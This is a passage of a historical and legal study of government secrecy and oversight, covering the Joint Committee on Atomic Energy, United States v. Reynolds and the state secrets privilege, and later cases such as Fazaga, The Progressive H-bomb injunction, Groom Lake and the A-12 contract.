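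Members also heard technical doubts from General James McCormack, who directed the Commission's weapons work. He told them that nobody yet knew how to ignite the fusion reaction, that a hydrogen bomb might be too heavy for an airplane, and that it would probably need large amounts of tritium, a rare form of hydrogen that existing reactors could not make in quantity. About a week later Lewis Strauss, a commissioner who favored the weapon, raised it with an adviser to President Truman. The adviser found that Truman seemed to know nothing about the bomb, which the committee had already been discussing.

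Scientists who wanted the bomb soon found allies on the committee. The physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez had lunch with McMahon and Representative Carl Hinshaw on October 10, and a week later McMahon asked the Commission for a special report. Edward Teller, the weapon's leading advocate, arranged to be at Los Alamos when three members visited later that month. Robert Oppenheimer, the skeptical chairman of the Commission's scientific advisory committee, summed up the Joint Committee's attitude in a private letter: "We must have a super, and we must have it fast."

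At the end of October 1949, Oppenheimer's group advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman overrode that advice on January 31, 1950, when he announced that work on the bomb would continue.

In a 1974 pamphlet, the Joint Committee listed the hydrogen bomb among projects it "expedited and supported." That claim is easier to defend than the view of admirers who have credited the committee with the decision to develop the bomb. Strauss and Lawrence were also lobbying the White House and the military, and Truman made the choice. But to refuse, he would have had to turn down the chairman of the committee that handled every atomic energy bill.

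The committee was in a far better position than the seven leaders of 1944. It took part before the decision and heard from the officials who would have to build the weapon. But it used this opportunity mainly to press for the bomb, and the rest of Congress had no comparable chance to hear the case against it.

### The strongest committee, or a promoter?

Green and Rosenthal called the Joint Committee "probably the most powerful congressional committee in the history of the nation." They argued that it influenced the executive mostly by joining its deliberations and less by legislating. The committee also weakened executive privilege, the president's claim to keep internal advice from Congress. Strauss, who became the Commission's chairman in 1953, made a similar claim when he withheld some information on the grounds that he was also a confidential adviser to President Eisenhower. Senator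 Clinton Anderson led the committee's resistance, and Strauss declined another term in 1958. The commission on the September 11 attacks admired the committee's record enough to propose a joint intelligence committee on the same model in 2004. CIA's *The Precedent of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* notes that Senator Mike Mansfield had made a similar proposal decades earlier.

The same study contains much of the case against the committee. Green and Rosenthal considered its "positive sense of mission," which was to develop nuclear power, to be its essence. The committee disregarded budget ceilings that impeded programs it wanted, and from 1957 it used authorization bills to start projects that the executive opposed. Its 1974 pamphlet described its "watchdog" role as making sure that the program made "adequate progress" and spent public money wisely. Those are reasonable things to check,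 but they do not address whether a program should exist.

Symington was shocked by what he found after joining the committee, and especially disturbed by Vice Admiral Hyman Rickover's influence there. Rickover was promoting nuclear ships and submarines that cost billions of dollars. In 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry."

Political scientists call an overseer captured when it serves the interests of those it oversees. The term only partly fits this committee, because in the early 1950s the Commission was often cautious and the committee pushed it to expand. The relationship was unhealthy because both wanted more nuclear technology, while secrecy and technical difficulty kept most potential critics from following the argument. The committee and the executive usually settled their differences in private before Congress received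 a single bill.

Defenders of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy argued that supporting atomic technology was part of its job, since Congress had told it to study the "development" and use of atomic energy as well as its control. The committee also pointed out that most of its recent hearings had been public, and that its yearly review of the budget gave other members of Congress information they needed. Admirers credited it with saving the *Nautilus*, the first nuclear submarine, from hostile Navy officers, and Green and Rosenthal thought American nuclear technology would have been considerably less advanced without it. A committee less interested in the subject might also never have learned enough to challenge anyone.

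These are good replies to the charge that the committee was weak or lazy. They are less convincing on reactor safety, because members who counted each new reactor as a success had little reason to look for grounds to delay one.

### Why Congress abolished it

The committee lost its influence when Congress became divided over nuclear power. As commercial reactors began to operate, safety groups objected that the Commission both promoted and regulated the industry. Some of the committee's members began to share these worries, while others wanted to turn the committee into one on energy in general. In 1973 Dixie Lee Ray, the Commission's new chair, reorganized the agency's staff without the committee's approval, and the committee was too divided to stop her.

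In 1974 President Gerald Ford signed a law that replaced the Atomic Energy Commission with two agencies, one to regulate nuclear power and one to develop energy. That October, the House gave oversight of civilian nuclear energy to another of its committees. In January 1977 the House's Democratic majority stripped the Joint Committee of its power. According to press reports at the time, liberals wanted to slow the development of nuclear energy and give more weight to concerns about public health, the environment and the spread of nuclear weapons.

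The Congressional Research Service dates the committee's formal abolition to August 5, 1977, while OpenJurist dates the repealing law to September 20. Congress may have held its final vote on the first date, and the president may have signed the law on the second. The duty to inform Congress continued after the committee was abolished. The U.S. Code requires the secretary of energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to keep the ordinary committees with jurisdiction "fully and currently informed."

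### The five questions

Officials briefed the Joint Committee's 18 members and their staff, who passed little on to the rest of Congress. Lilienthal confided to Speaker Rayburn in 1949 that the committee had failed to keep Congress informed. From 1951, up to three of the Joint Committee's senators could sit with the Senate Appropriations Committee when it considered the atomic budget. The House Appropriations Committee refused a similar arrangement.

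The committee often heard of plans before officials carried them out, but news of problems could reach it late. In February 1949 employees of the Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, found that a bottle holding 289 grams of uranium was missing. The Commission told McMahon 79 days later, and the *New York Daily News* published the story three weeks after that. Commission officials said they had recovered most of the uranium and that nobody had stolen it.

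Committee members could understand the program much better than Rayburn and Thomas had in 1944, because they had a permanent staff, years of experience, and the right to question scientists such as Oppenheimer. They did not always use these advantages well. During the 1949 hearings, Walter Zinn, the director of Argonne and one of the country's leading reactor designers, had to explain to them what was in a bottle of uranium that had gone missing from the laboratory.

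The committee could start programs, delay them, rewrite their budgets and make trouble for nominees. It had much less power over a president determined to withhold something, as Truman did after the Soviet test.

The public gradually learned a good deal about civilian nuclear power but much less about the weapons. Voters in 1949 could not judge McMahon's belief that the country could never have enough bombs, because the government kept the number secret. It did not officially reveal the current size of the arsenal until May 2010, 61 years after McMahon raised the question in Detroit. The first Trump administration then withheld the figure for three years before the Biden administration released it again, according to FAS's *After Trump Secrecy, Biden Administration Restores US Nuclear Weapons Transparency*.

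## United States v. Reynolds and the state secrets privilege

The state secrets privilege lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit by showing a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security. The Supreme Court set the modern rules for it in United States v. Reynolds (1953), a case about a bomber that had crashed while testing secret equipment. By then the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had a statutory right to information about atomic weapons, but no similar statute gave judges access to military secrets. The Court therefore had to decide how much judges could demand to see. It upheld the government's claim without reading the document the government wanted to withhold.

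### The crash and the widows' suit

On October 6, 1948, an Air Force B-29 took off for Orlando, Florida, to test secret electronic equipment. An engine caught fire, and the plane crashed at Waycross, Georgia, killing nine of the thirteen people on board. According to the appeals court's opinion, *Reynolds v. United States* (Maris, 1951), three of the dead were civilian engineers whose employers were helping to develop the equipment.

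The engineers' widows sued in 1949 under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which makes the United States liable for negligence much as a private person would be. They had to prove that the Air Force had been careless, but the crash had destroyed much of the evidence and only the Air Force had been able to investigate. When they asked what had gone wrong, the government replied that the manifold pressure in one engine had dropped at about 19,000 feet. The widows then asked for the official accident report and the statements of the three surviving crew members. In June 1950 the trial judge, William Kirkpatrick, ruled that they should have both. He remarked that the government had its investigators' findings and obviously knew more than it had told the widows.

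Secretary of the Air Force Thomas Finletter first justified the refusal in a July letter to Kirkpatrick, writing that accident reports had to stay confidential so that the service could collect the information it needed to prevent more crashes. At a hearing in August, he filed a formal claim of privilege, which added that the plane had been on a "confidential mission" with confidential equipment aboard. The Supreme Court later quoted the phrase as "highly secret mission," but two appeals court opinions that reproduce the claim, from 1951 and 2005, use "confidential." The Air Force's senior lawyer, Reginald Harmon, swore that releasing the documents would seriously hamper national security, flying safety and the development of secret equipment. He offered to let the widows' lawyers question the survivors, at government expense, about anything that was not classified.

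Kirkpatrick then ordered the government to show the documents to him alone so that he could decide whether they contained secrets. The government refused. In October 1950 he treated the Air Force's negligence as proved, a penalty that court rules allow against any litigant who withholds evidence. He later awarded the widows damages. ABA Journal's *Problems and Genesis of State Secrets Privilege Detailed in Book*, published about 60 years after the crash, puts the awards at roughly $500,000 each in dollars at the time of publication.

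### The appeals court's answer

The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and nearby states, upheld the award in December 1951. Judge Maris rejected Finletter's argument about flying safety. He reasoned that private companies would also find it convenient to keep their accident investigations confidential, but the law does not let them. He warned that it was "but a small step" from such a privilege to one that protected officials from embarrassment.

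Maris accepted that military and diplomatic secrets are privileged, but held that a judge must decide whether a document contains any by reading it privately, without the other side present. The government had argued that this decision belonged to the secretary alone. Maris thought that accepting this argument would "abdicate the judicial function," and he saw no danger in trusting judges, whose constitutional responsibility was as great as that of department heads. If a judge needed background knowledge to recognize a secret, the government could supply that privately too.

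Under this ruling, the government could still withhold the report, but it would then lose on the question of negligence.

### The Supreme Court's test

Chief Justice Fred Vinson wrote the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), which reversed the award. The government claimed that department heads could withhold any document they chose. Vinson declined to decide that question, relied instead on the narrower privilege for military secrets, and set out how a court should handle it.

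Only the government can claim or waive the privilege, so it must intervene if a lawsuit between two companies puts a secret at risk. The head of the department that controls the information must lodge a formal claim after personally considering the matter. Vinson intended this to stop officials from invoking the privilege lightly. In *The State Secrets Privilege*, a report for Congress, Elsea and Liu (2022) consider the requirement easy to meet because a written statement is enough. Secretary of State Marco Rubio (2025) met it in a suit over a deported man by declaring that he had discussed the details with knowledgeable employees and that disclosure could harm foreign relations and national security.

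The judge must then assess whether there is a "reasonable danger" that producing the evidence would expose military matters that should stay secret. Vinson insisted that control over evidence could not be left "to the caprice of executive officers," but he also worried that a judge who inquired too closely would force disclosure of the secret. He drew his solution from the privilege against self-incrimination. A witness who refuses to answer a question need not confess to show that the answer would be dangerous, because the judge can usually tell from the question and its setting.

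Under *Reynolds*, how closely a judge should examine a privilege claim depends on how much the plaintiff needs the evidence. The judge should not accept the claim lightly when the need is strong, but a formal claim made in plausible circumstances will prevail when the need is doubtful. Once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, no amount of need can overcome the privilege.

Vinson wrote that if the circumstances alone show a reasonable danger, a judge should not put the secret at risk by insisting on seeing the evidence, even privately in chambers. If the circumstances leave doubt and the plaintiff's need is great, the judge may insist on seeing it. Elsea and Liu cite *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), in which an appeals court approved a private reading because the plaintiffs' suit depended on the information. The government may also give the judge a classified explanation of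 the danger without handing over the evidence.

Vinson found that the circumstances of the B-29 crash justified the claim of privilege. The country was preparing for its defense, air power was vital, and the plane had been testing secret electronics, so there was a reasonable danger that the accident report would mention them. He thought the widows' need for the report was slight because they had turned down the chance to question the survivors. Nothing suggested that the electronics had caused the crash, so the widows could probably learn the cause without touching on secrets.

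This last point could also have supported the widows, because if the equipment had nothing to do with the fire, Kirkpatrick could probably have removed the references to it and released the rest of the report. Kirkpatrick had also explained why questioning the survivors was a poor substitute for the report. The survivors were under military authority, more than 18 months had passed, and the widows lacked the expertise to recognize a technical clue. Vinson's opinion does not respond to those points.

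Justices Hugo Black, Felix Frankfurter and Robert Jackson dissented, substantially for the reasons Maris had given. The majority's ruling kept the report out of the case but allowed the suit to continue. The widows settled for 75 percent of Kirkpatrick's award before he could take up the case again.

### The Totten bar

The Totten bar is a separate rule under which courts dismiss outright a suit whose very subject is a secret agreement with the government. It comes from *Totten v. United States* (1876), in which the estate of a Union spy sued for wages it said President Abraham Lincoln had promised him during the Civil War. The Supreme Court held that both parties to such a contract must have understood they could never speak of it, so a lawsuit would itself break the agreement.

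A successful claim of privilege removes particular evidence, and the plaintiff may still win with what remains. The Totten bar ends the case before the court considers any evidence. The Court applied it again in *Tenet v. Doe* (2005), to people who said they had spied for the CIA during the Cold War, and relied on it in 2011 to leave a dispute over a stealth aircraft contract unresolved. People who sign secret contracts have arguably accepted the risk that a court will not hear their claims, unlike people whom the government has secretly watched or detained.

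After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Bush administration began asking courts to dismiss suits over surveillance and detention on the ground that their "very subject matter" was secret. In *The State Secrets Sidestep*, Goitein, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute, argued that this deliberately blurred the two rules. Goitein described three grounds on which courts began dismissing suits at the outset: the plaintiffs could not prove their case without secrets, the defendants could not answer it without them, or the secrets were too entangled with everything else to hold a trial without risking their disclosure.

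Goitein objected most strongly to dismissing a suit because the defendant needs secret evidence. If a witness dies, both sides go on without the testimony, and sometimes that hurts the defendant. Goitein thought the privilege should work the same way, particularly when the defendant is the government and can choose whether secrecy is worth losing a defense. Antonin Scalia defended the opposite view as an appeals judge in 1984. He had seen secret evidence that disproved a plaintiff's claim, and wrote that it would be "a mockery of justice" to let the plaintiff persuade a jury of something the court knew to be false. His argument is persuasive when a judge has read the evidence, as Scalia had, but much less so when the court has only the government's word that a defense exists.

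### The accident report in 2000

Judith Palya Loether was the daughter of Albert Palya, one of the engineers who died at Waycross. According to *Herring v. United States* (Aldisert, 2005), she learned through internet research in early 2000 that the government had declassified its records of military aircraft accidents, and she ordered those on the crash. The records described the negligence behind the crash. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press noted that they mentioned "secret electronic gear" but did not detail how it worked.

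The report did reveal a few facts about the mission. It named the unit in charge, the 3150th Electronics Squadron, and recorded that the project needed a plane that could drop bombs and fly at 20,000 feet or more. A careful reader might have guessed that the equipment was for high-altitude bombing.

Loether and other relatives, including the one surviving widow, asked the Supreme Court in 2003 to revisit the case, and the Court refused. They then sued in Philadelphia for fraud on the court, seeking the quarter of the original award that the widows had given up. The trial judge dismissed the suit in 2004, and the Third Circuit affirmed in September 2005. The families asked the Supreme Court for review that December, but the ruling still stands.

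Judge Aldisert wrote that reopening a judgment so old and so final should be "a steep cliff-face to scale." The families had to show that an officer of the court had intentionally committed a fraud aimed at the court and had deceived it. Because they were in effect accusing Finletter and Harmon of perjury, they also had to show that the two men's sworn statements had no truthful interpretation. The judges found a truthful interpretation of Finletter's claim, which objected to disclosing the airplane's equipment, "its mission or information concerning its operation or performance." They read "its" as referring to the B-29, as the widows' own brief to the Supreme Court had. On that reading, if the workings of the B-29 were secret, a report on why one had crashed fell within the claim.

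That reasoning clears the Air Force of lying to the courts, but it does not show that the Supreme Court was right in 1953. Vinson had upheld the privilege because the report would probably mention the electronic equipment, not because it would explain how a B-29 worked. The Third Circuit also said it did not need to decide whether the facts about the mission and the equipment were sensitive.

Critics of *Reynolds* believe that the report held no real secret, and the journalist Barry Siegel tells the story this way in his book on the case, *Claim of Privilege*, according to the ABA Journal. If they are right, the privilege protected the Air Force from an embarrassing finding of negligence, roughly what Maris had feared. The constitutional scholar Louis Fisher argued that the Supreme Court would have done better to uphold the widows' award or have the document read in private, according to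 the Federation of American Scientists.

On the other reading, details that look harmless now could have mattered to the Soviet Union then. The trial judge in 2004 thought the report might reasonably have revealed something about the progress of Air Force engineering, if not about the secret mission. Aldisert added that it was nearly impossible to know which trivial-seeming facts would have interested a Soviet spy fifty years earlier. Under what courts call the "mosaic" theory, an enemy analyst can combine facts that mean little separately, and a judge with no intelligence experience may not recognize which fact the analyst is missing.

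The mosaic theory is a reasonable argument against publishing the whole report in 1950, but a weaker one against showing it to Kirkpatrick. He had proposed to read it alone, and Air Force officers could have told him which details worried them. The squadron's name and the plane's required altitude had little bearing on who was to blame for the fire, so the widows might well have received the findings on negligence with those details blacked out.

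### Abu Zubaydah and Fazaga

The Supreme Court returned to the privilege in two cases in March 2022 and sided with the government in both. In *United States v. Zubaydah*, a prisoner known as Abu Zubaydah, whom the CIA had held in secret after 2001, sought testimony from two former CIA contractors for a criminal investigation in Poland. Journalists and others had long reported that the agency ran a prison there, but the government had never confirmed the location. The Court held that classified information the government has neither confirmed nor denied can remain privileged even if it seems to be public.

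The ruling is partly reasonable, because official confirmation removes doubts that press reports leave and may expose an ally that had relied on American silence. Goitein nevertheless considered it a dangerous precedent that extends secrecy to matters of public record. She also thought its reach was limited. The justices did not have to decide whether to read privileged evidence in private, and they ended the suit because it was brought under an unusual statute solely to gather evidence.

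The test has changed little, although its scope seems wider than in 1953. The Court restated the "reasonable danger" standard in *Zubaydah* without the word "military," as quoted in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, a 2025 government brief by Sauer, Shumate and colleagues. Maris had already assumed in 1951 that the privilege covered diplomatic secrets.

*FBI v. Fazaga* began in 2011, when three Muslim men in Southern California sued the FBI. They alleged that it had sent an informant, Craig Monteilh, into mosques in 2006 and 2007 to collect information on hundreds or even thousands of people because of their religion. The FBI responded that the operation had focused on fewer than 25 individuals and aimed to prevent terrorism. It argued that to prove this, it would have to reveal whom it had investigated and why. The trial judge reviewed classified declarations and dismissed most of the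 case, including a claim about unlawful searches that the government had not asked the court to dismiss on secrecy grounds.

The plaintiffs relied on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which has a procedure for judges to examine secret surveillance records in private and decide whether the surveillance was lawful. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, held that this procedure replaced the privilege in cases about such surveillance. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, in an opinion by Justice Samuel Alito, who had sat on the *Herring* panel in 2005. He reasoned that a judge applying the act decides whether surveillance was lawful, while a judge applying the privilege decides whether disclosure would do harm. Evidence can therefore stay secret even if the government obtained it illegally.

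Goitein found this incoherent because a trial judge facing both procedures still has to choose one. The decision also makes it harder for Congress to direct judges on national security, a power the Court had acknowledged in *Egan*. Congress had told judges to read surveillance records, but that instruction was not specific enough to displace the privilege.

The Court did not decide whether the privilege applied to the evidence in *Fazaga*, when a valid claim of privilege justifies dismissing a suit that does not involve secret contracts, or how far the privilege rests on the Constitution.

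### Rulings and disputes of 2025 and 2026

In December 2024, the Ninth Circuit accepted that the privilege covered at least some of the FBI's information, but held that the government could not get the case dismissed merely by asserting that it had a secret defense. The trial judge would have to find that the secret evidence established a valid defense, and could read that evidence in private to decide. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had applied a similar standard since 2007, requiring a defense to be "meritorious and not merely plausible."

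The government asked the Supreme Court to reverse. Sauer and colleagues argued that a valid claim removes the evidence from the case entirely, so a judge cannot use it to decide who should win, even in private. They added that any disclosure risks a leak. Wang, Danforth-Scott and colleagues (2025) replied for the plaintiffs in *Brief in Opposition* that the ruling did not force the government to show anyone anything. The government could withhold the evidence and go to trial without it. If it wanted to use the secret to win, one option was for the judge to read the evidence in private, and the government could object again if the judge ordered this. The plaintiffs' argument seems stronger, because the government wanted to benefit from evidence that it would not let anyone weigh.

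In 2025, Monteilh recanted, writing that much of what he had sworn to was false and that he had wanted revenge on the FBI. On April 6, 2026, the Supreme Court set aside the Ninth Circuit's decision and sent the case back for the trial judge to consider the new facts, as Bloomberg Government's *US High Court Tosses Ninth Circuit Ruling in State-Secrets Case* (2026) reported. The case was then 15 years old and had not got past the government's motion to dismiss. The justices did not choose between the two circuits' standards, but their order means the Ninth Circuit's is no longer binding. The D.C. Circuit's older version remains in force.

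Two disputes over deportations in 2025 tested how far trial judges could challenge the government's use of the privilege. In one, the Trump administration invoked it in March to avoid telling Judge James Boasberg more about flights that had taken Venezuelan migrants to El Salvador. NPR (2025) cited law professor Ashley Deeks, who found this notable because the judge himself was asking the questions, to learn whether officials had disobeyed his order. An appeals court stopped Boasberg's contempt inquiry in April 2026 as "a clear abuse of discretion," according to Bloomberg Law's *Boasberg Contempt Hearing for Noem Found on Appeal to Be ‘Abuse’* (2026). The dispute does not appear to have produced a ruling on the privilege itself.

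The other dispute concerned Kilmar Abrego Garcia, the deported man in whose case Rubio had filed his declaration. Government lawyers objected to giving details of the efforts to bring him back, even to the judge in private. Judge Paula Xinis told them in May 2025 that their explanation was inadequate and amounted to "take my word for it," according to the Marshall Independent's *Judge* (2025). Her complaint shows that a cabinet secretary's formal claim does not automatically satisfy a judge, though she was applying the 1953 test rather than changing it.

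### Internal review and the reform bills

The Justice Department has its own procedure for deciding when to invoke the privilege. Attorney General Eric Holder issued the policy in September 2009, after President Obama criticized his predecessor's use of the privilege. The policy set a higher standard for claims and required several layers of approval. The department later updated it, and told the Ninth Circuit in 2022 that the claim in *Fazaga* still met the standard. Officials reviewed the case again before going to the Supreme Court in 2025 and reached the same conclusion.

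Internal reviewers can see all the evidence, consult the agencies that understand it, and drop a weak claim before a judge has to rule. But the same department also defends the government in these suits, so it has an interest in finding the privilege necessary. Goitein wrote that the policy changed nothing in practice, because the department reviewed the cases it had inherited and kept pressing the Bush administration's arguments in every one. A successful policy would lead officials to abandon some claims, but nobody outside the government can tell how many they considered and abandoned.

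Members of Congress have tried to put the rules into a statute. In 2008 Senators Edward Kennedy and Arlen Specter sponsored a bill, S. 2533, that would have had judges examine the disputed evidence instead of relying on officials' descriptions of it. In his testimony on the bill, *Examining the State Secrets Privilege*, Fisher called the bill thoughtful and constructive and said that Congress was the right branch to supply the missing procedures. Neither that bill nor its successors became law.

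Opponents of such bills can use two arguments that the government still makes in court. First, Sauer and colleagues trace the privilege partly to the president's constitutional duties to protect national security and conduct foreign affairs, which would limit what Congress could change. Second, each additional reader increases the risk of a leak. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in *Zubaydah* that private review by judges "poses a very real national security threat."

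It is doubtful that the Constitution bars Congress from regulating the privilege at all. Goitein pointed out that Congress shares power over national security information and has legislated on it for a century, including in the Atomic Energy Act. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a law group that supported the *Fazaga* plaintiffs, added that dismissing a suit over illegal conduct affects the powers of Congress and the courts as well as the president's. The Court in *Reynolds* described the privilege as part of the law of evidence, which Congress can ordinarily revise.

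The practical argument deserves more weight, but judges already handle secrets in other settings. They may read classified records in private in FOIA suits, and a separate statute lets them replace secret documents with unclassified summaries in criminal trials. These statutes do not remove the risk of leaks, and a summary can be misleading, but they show that Congress has accepted some risk when it thought a fair hearing was worth it. Congress has not written a similar guarantee for plaintiffs in other civil suits.

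### The five questions

No judge read the accident report while the widows' case was pending. Finletter, Harmon and the Air Force's investigators knew what it contained, and every court that ruled on the privilege relied on their account of it. The widows learned only that one engine had lost pressure.

Kirkpatrick asked for the report less than two years after the crash, when it could still affect the outcome. A family found it in 2000, but by then the law favored keeping the old judgment final over correcting it.

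A federal judge could have understood most of the accident report, which was far simpler than a reactor design, but judging the military value of a stray detail is harder. The Air Force never tried to explain that value to Judge Kirkpatrick in private, so the claim that judges could not assess such material was not tested in this case.

By treating negligence as proved, Kirkpatrick held the government liable without forcing it to reveal the secret. This was an effective remedy for the trial court, but the Supreme Court took it away in 1953. Since then, the government has faced no penalty in a civil suit for making a valid claim, and the plaintiff bears the consequences of losing the evidence. Judges can still reject a claim, demand a better explanation or insist on reading the document, but they have to decide whether to do so based on what the government has told them.

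The public knew more about the secret in *Reynolds* than it had known about the funding of the atomic bomb. The crash, the lawsuit and the government's refusal to hand over the Air Force's report were all on record, but no outsider learned what the report said for more than half a century.

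## Secret weapons and secret sites in court after Reynolds

The secret equipment in *Reynolds* probably had nothing to do with why the bomber crashed, but in several later disputes the secret technology was the subject of the lawsuit. These cases concerned the design of a hydrogen bomb, the waste from a hidden air base, the construction of stealth aircraft, and software for analyzing intelligence. The government could usually meet the *Reynolds* test, which requires a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security. Judges had more difficulty deciding what to do with a claim that nobody could prove or answer without the secret.

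### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979, freelance writer Howard Morland finished an article on how a hydrogen bomb works for *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. The managing editor sent the Department of Energy a copy to check for accuracy. Officials replied that a significant portion of it was Restricted Data, nuclear information that is secret by statute no matter who produces it, and offered to help rewrite that portion. The magazine declined, and the government sued on March 8, according to *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin.

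The Atomic Energy Act forbids anyone to disclose Restricted Data with reason to believe that it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. It also lets the government ask a judge to stop the disclosure. The editors argued that Morland had only collected facts that any diligent person could find. The government replied that the core of the article had never appeared in print, and that it could classify even public information if a writer combined the pieces in a way that threatened immediate and irreparable harm.

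Judge Robert Warren ruled for the government in late March. He relied partly on the physicist Hans Bethe, who swore that the public literature did not reveal the design Morland described. Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and many skilled scientists, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys." He rested his decision on what he called the "disparity of risk," reasoning that a mistake in silencing the magazine could be corrected later, while a mistake in letting it publish might lead to nuclear war.

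That argument is hard to answer, but it would justify suppressing almost anything about a weapon of mass destruction, because Warren never estimated how much the article raised the risk. Some of his evidence was also ambiguous. He noted that only five countries had hydrogen bombs about 26 years after the first American test, and took this as a sign that the information was hard to obtain, but the industry needed to build one could explain the small number just as well. To show that an expert can extract new knowledge from public material, he cited the physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. But foreign governments also had experts who could do this.

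Scientists supporting the magazine made a similar point in affidavits it published as *The United States vs. The Progressive*. They wrote that the basic "secret" took up eleven lines of the manuscript, and that many competent scientists in the United States or abroad might be able to work it out from public documents and ordinary physics.

The restraint lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. The editor, Erwin Knoll, told MPR (1979), a public radio network, that it also barred him from confirming or denying what other people published if doing so would give a clue to Morland's text. The *Milwaukee Sentinel* sent a reporter to search public libraries in Milwaukee and Waukegan, Illinois, and Knoll could not say whether the reporter had found the same secret.

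Other newspapers then published the information, which made an injunction against one magazine useless. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November 1979, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc* recounts. The lawsuit had delayed the editors without keeping the information secret, and it may have contributed to the disclosure by publicizing that a secret existed.

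No appeals court ruled on the injunction, so the case left only one trial judge's preliminary ruling that the government can suppress an idea a private person worked out, at least for nuclear weapons. Judge Warren called the statute the "most vital difference" between this case and the Pentagon Papers case, in which the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. But he also concluded that the danger would have justified an injunction without any statute. For a technology outside the Atomic Energy Act, the government would have to rely on that second conclusion, which is much less secure. The Federation of American Scientists had warned him that similar conflicts could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA.

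### The workers at Groom Lake

In 1994, former workers at a secret Air Force base near Groom Lake, Nevada, popularly known as Area 51, sued over its hazardous waste. They said open burning of waste there had poisoned them, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *High court won't review "state secrets" privilege in 'Area 51' case* (1998). The government had repeatedly refused to acknowledge that the base existed.

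The workers relied on the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, a 1976 law on hazardous waste. It requires federal agencies to list the sites where they keep such waste, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to inspect them. Both must make their reports public. Helen Frost, a worker's widow, and several anonymous workers sued the Air Force for violating the law, and Stella Kasza and others sued the EPA for failing to enforce it. The Ninth Circuit decided both appeals in *Kasza v. Browner* (1998).

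Sheila Widnall, the secretary of the Air Force, claimed the state secrets privilege over ten categories of information, from program names and budgets to "security sensitive environmental data." She invoked the mosaic theory, under which harmless facts can together reveal a secret. The Air Force would not confirm that the base had any hazardous waste. Frost called this absurd, but all her claims required proof that the waste existed. Judge Philip Pro accepted that Frost had a compelling need for the evidence but found the privilege claim valid, so under *Reynolds* he ruled for the Air Force. The appeals court agreed and held that the "very subject matter" of her suit was a state secret.

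The judges examined this claim more closely than those in *Reynolds* could. Pro and the three appeals judges read classified declarations from Widnall and a senior general. But the declarations gave the Air Force's own explanation of the danger, and Frost's lawyers could not see them or reply.

The Air Force never publicly explained why the waste was sensitive. One plausible reason is that waste can reveal what an aircraft is made of, and the Air Force counted materials among its stealth secrets in the A-12 case. That would be a good reason to prevent foreign governments from seeing a list of the chemicals, but a less convincing one for leaving workers without any ruling on whether the burning was legal.

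Kasza's suit achieved more. After it began, the EPA inspected the base, the Air Force completed its inventory of waste, and the two agencies signed an agreement on future compliance. Pro held that the court had nothing left to order on those points. But he ruled that the waste law made no exception for classified reports, so the EPA had to publish them unless the president exempted the base.

On September 29, 1995, President Bill Clinton exempted the base from any rule that would require disclosing classified information about it to unauthorized people. The law allowed this if he found it to be "in the paramount interest of the United States." Each exemption lasts only a year. Clinton issued another in 1999 and President George W. Bush issued one in 2002, in nearly identical words, according to the Federal Register's *Classified Information Concerning the Air Force's Operating Location Near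 Groom Lake, Nevada* (1999) and a White House memorandum of the same title (2002).

Judge Tashima, who agreed with the outcome in the Ninth Circuit, thought that the exemption should have been the only way to keep such reports secret. Congress had made the president personally responsible for exemptions and required a report every January on those granted. Under the privilege, he wrote, any department head could withhold the same information indefinitely, and "nobody reports to our elected representatives." The majority replied that an exemption releases an agency from the waste law, while the privilege governs evidence in court. The Supreme Court later reasoned similarly in *Fazaga*. Tashima's view is more persuasive as a matter of oversight, since officials have less reason to seek an exemption they must report to Congress if they can use the privilege without reporting it.

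The Supreme Court declined to hear the workers' appeal in November 1998. The workers had forced an inspection, but they never saw its results.

### The A-12 stealth aircraft

In 1988, the Navy hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas, which later became part of Boeing, to develop the A-12 Avenger, a stealth aircraft for its carriers, at a fixed price of $4.8 billion. By December 1990 the companies were almost two years late, and they offered to absorb a loss of $1.5 billion if the Navy would cover their costs from then on. The Navy instead canceled the contract for default in January 1991. The companies had spent $3.88 billion by then, and the government had paid them $2.68 billion. The Navy demanded back about $1.35 billion of that payment, for work it had never accepted.

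The companies sued, arguing that the government had learned how to design and build stealth aircraft from two earlier planes, the B-2 and the F-117A, and that its failure to share this "superior knowledge" excused their default. To let them make this argument, the government gave ten members of their legal team access to secret information on both planes, and four of them could see the most sensitive parts.

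This arrangement did not work. At a deposition in March 1993, a former Navy official revealed military secrets that neither side's lawyers had permission to know. Copies of the transcript circulated and lawyers quoted it in public filings for about a month before security officials noticed. A second leak followed in July. The Air Force then warned that even simple questions might expose covert programs, and the trial court stopped all inquiry into what the government had known. After years of appeals, the lower courts eventually found the companies in default and did not let them use the defense.

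In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that outcome. Justice Scalia thought it unrealistic to let the government pursue its claim while secrecy blocked the companies' answer. He relied on *Totten*, the case of the Civil War spy, and on an old rule of contract law that when public policy prevents a court from enforcing an agreement, the court leaves each party with the money and property it already has. Under this ruling, whose result Scalia described as "rough, very rough, equity," the government could not recover the $1.35 billion, and the companies could not recover the $1.2 billion they had spent beyond the Navy's payments.

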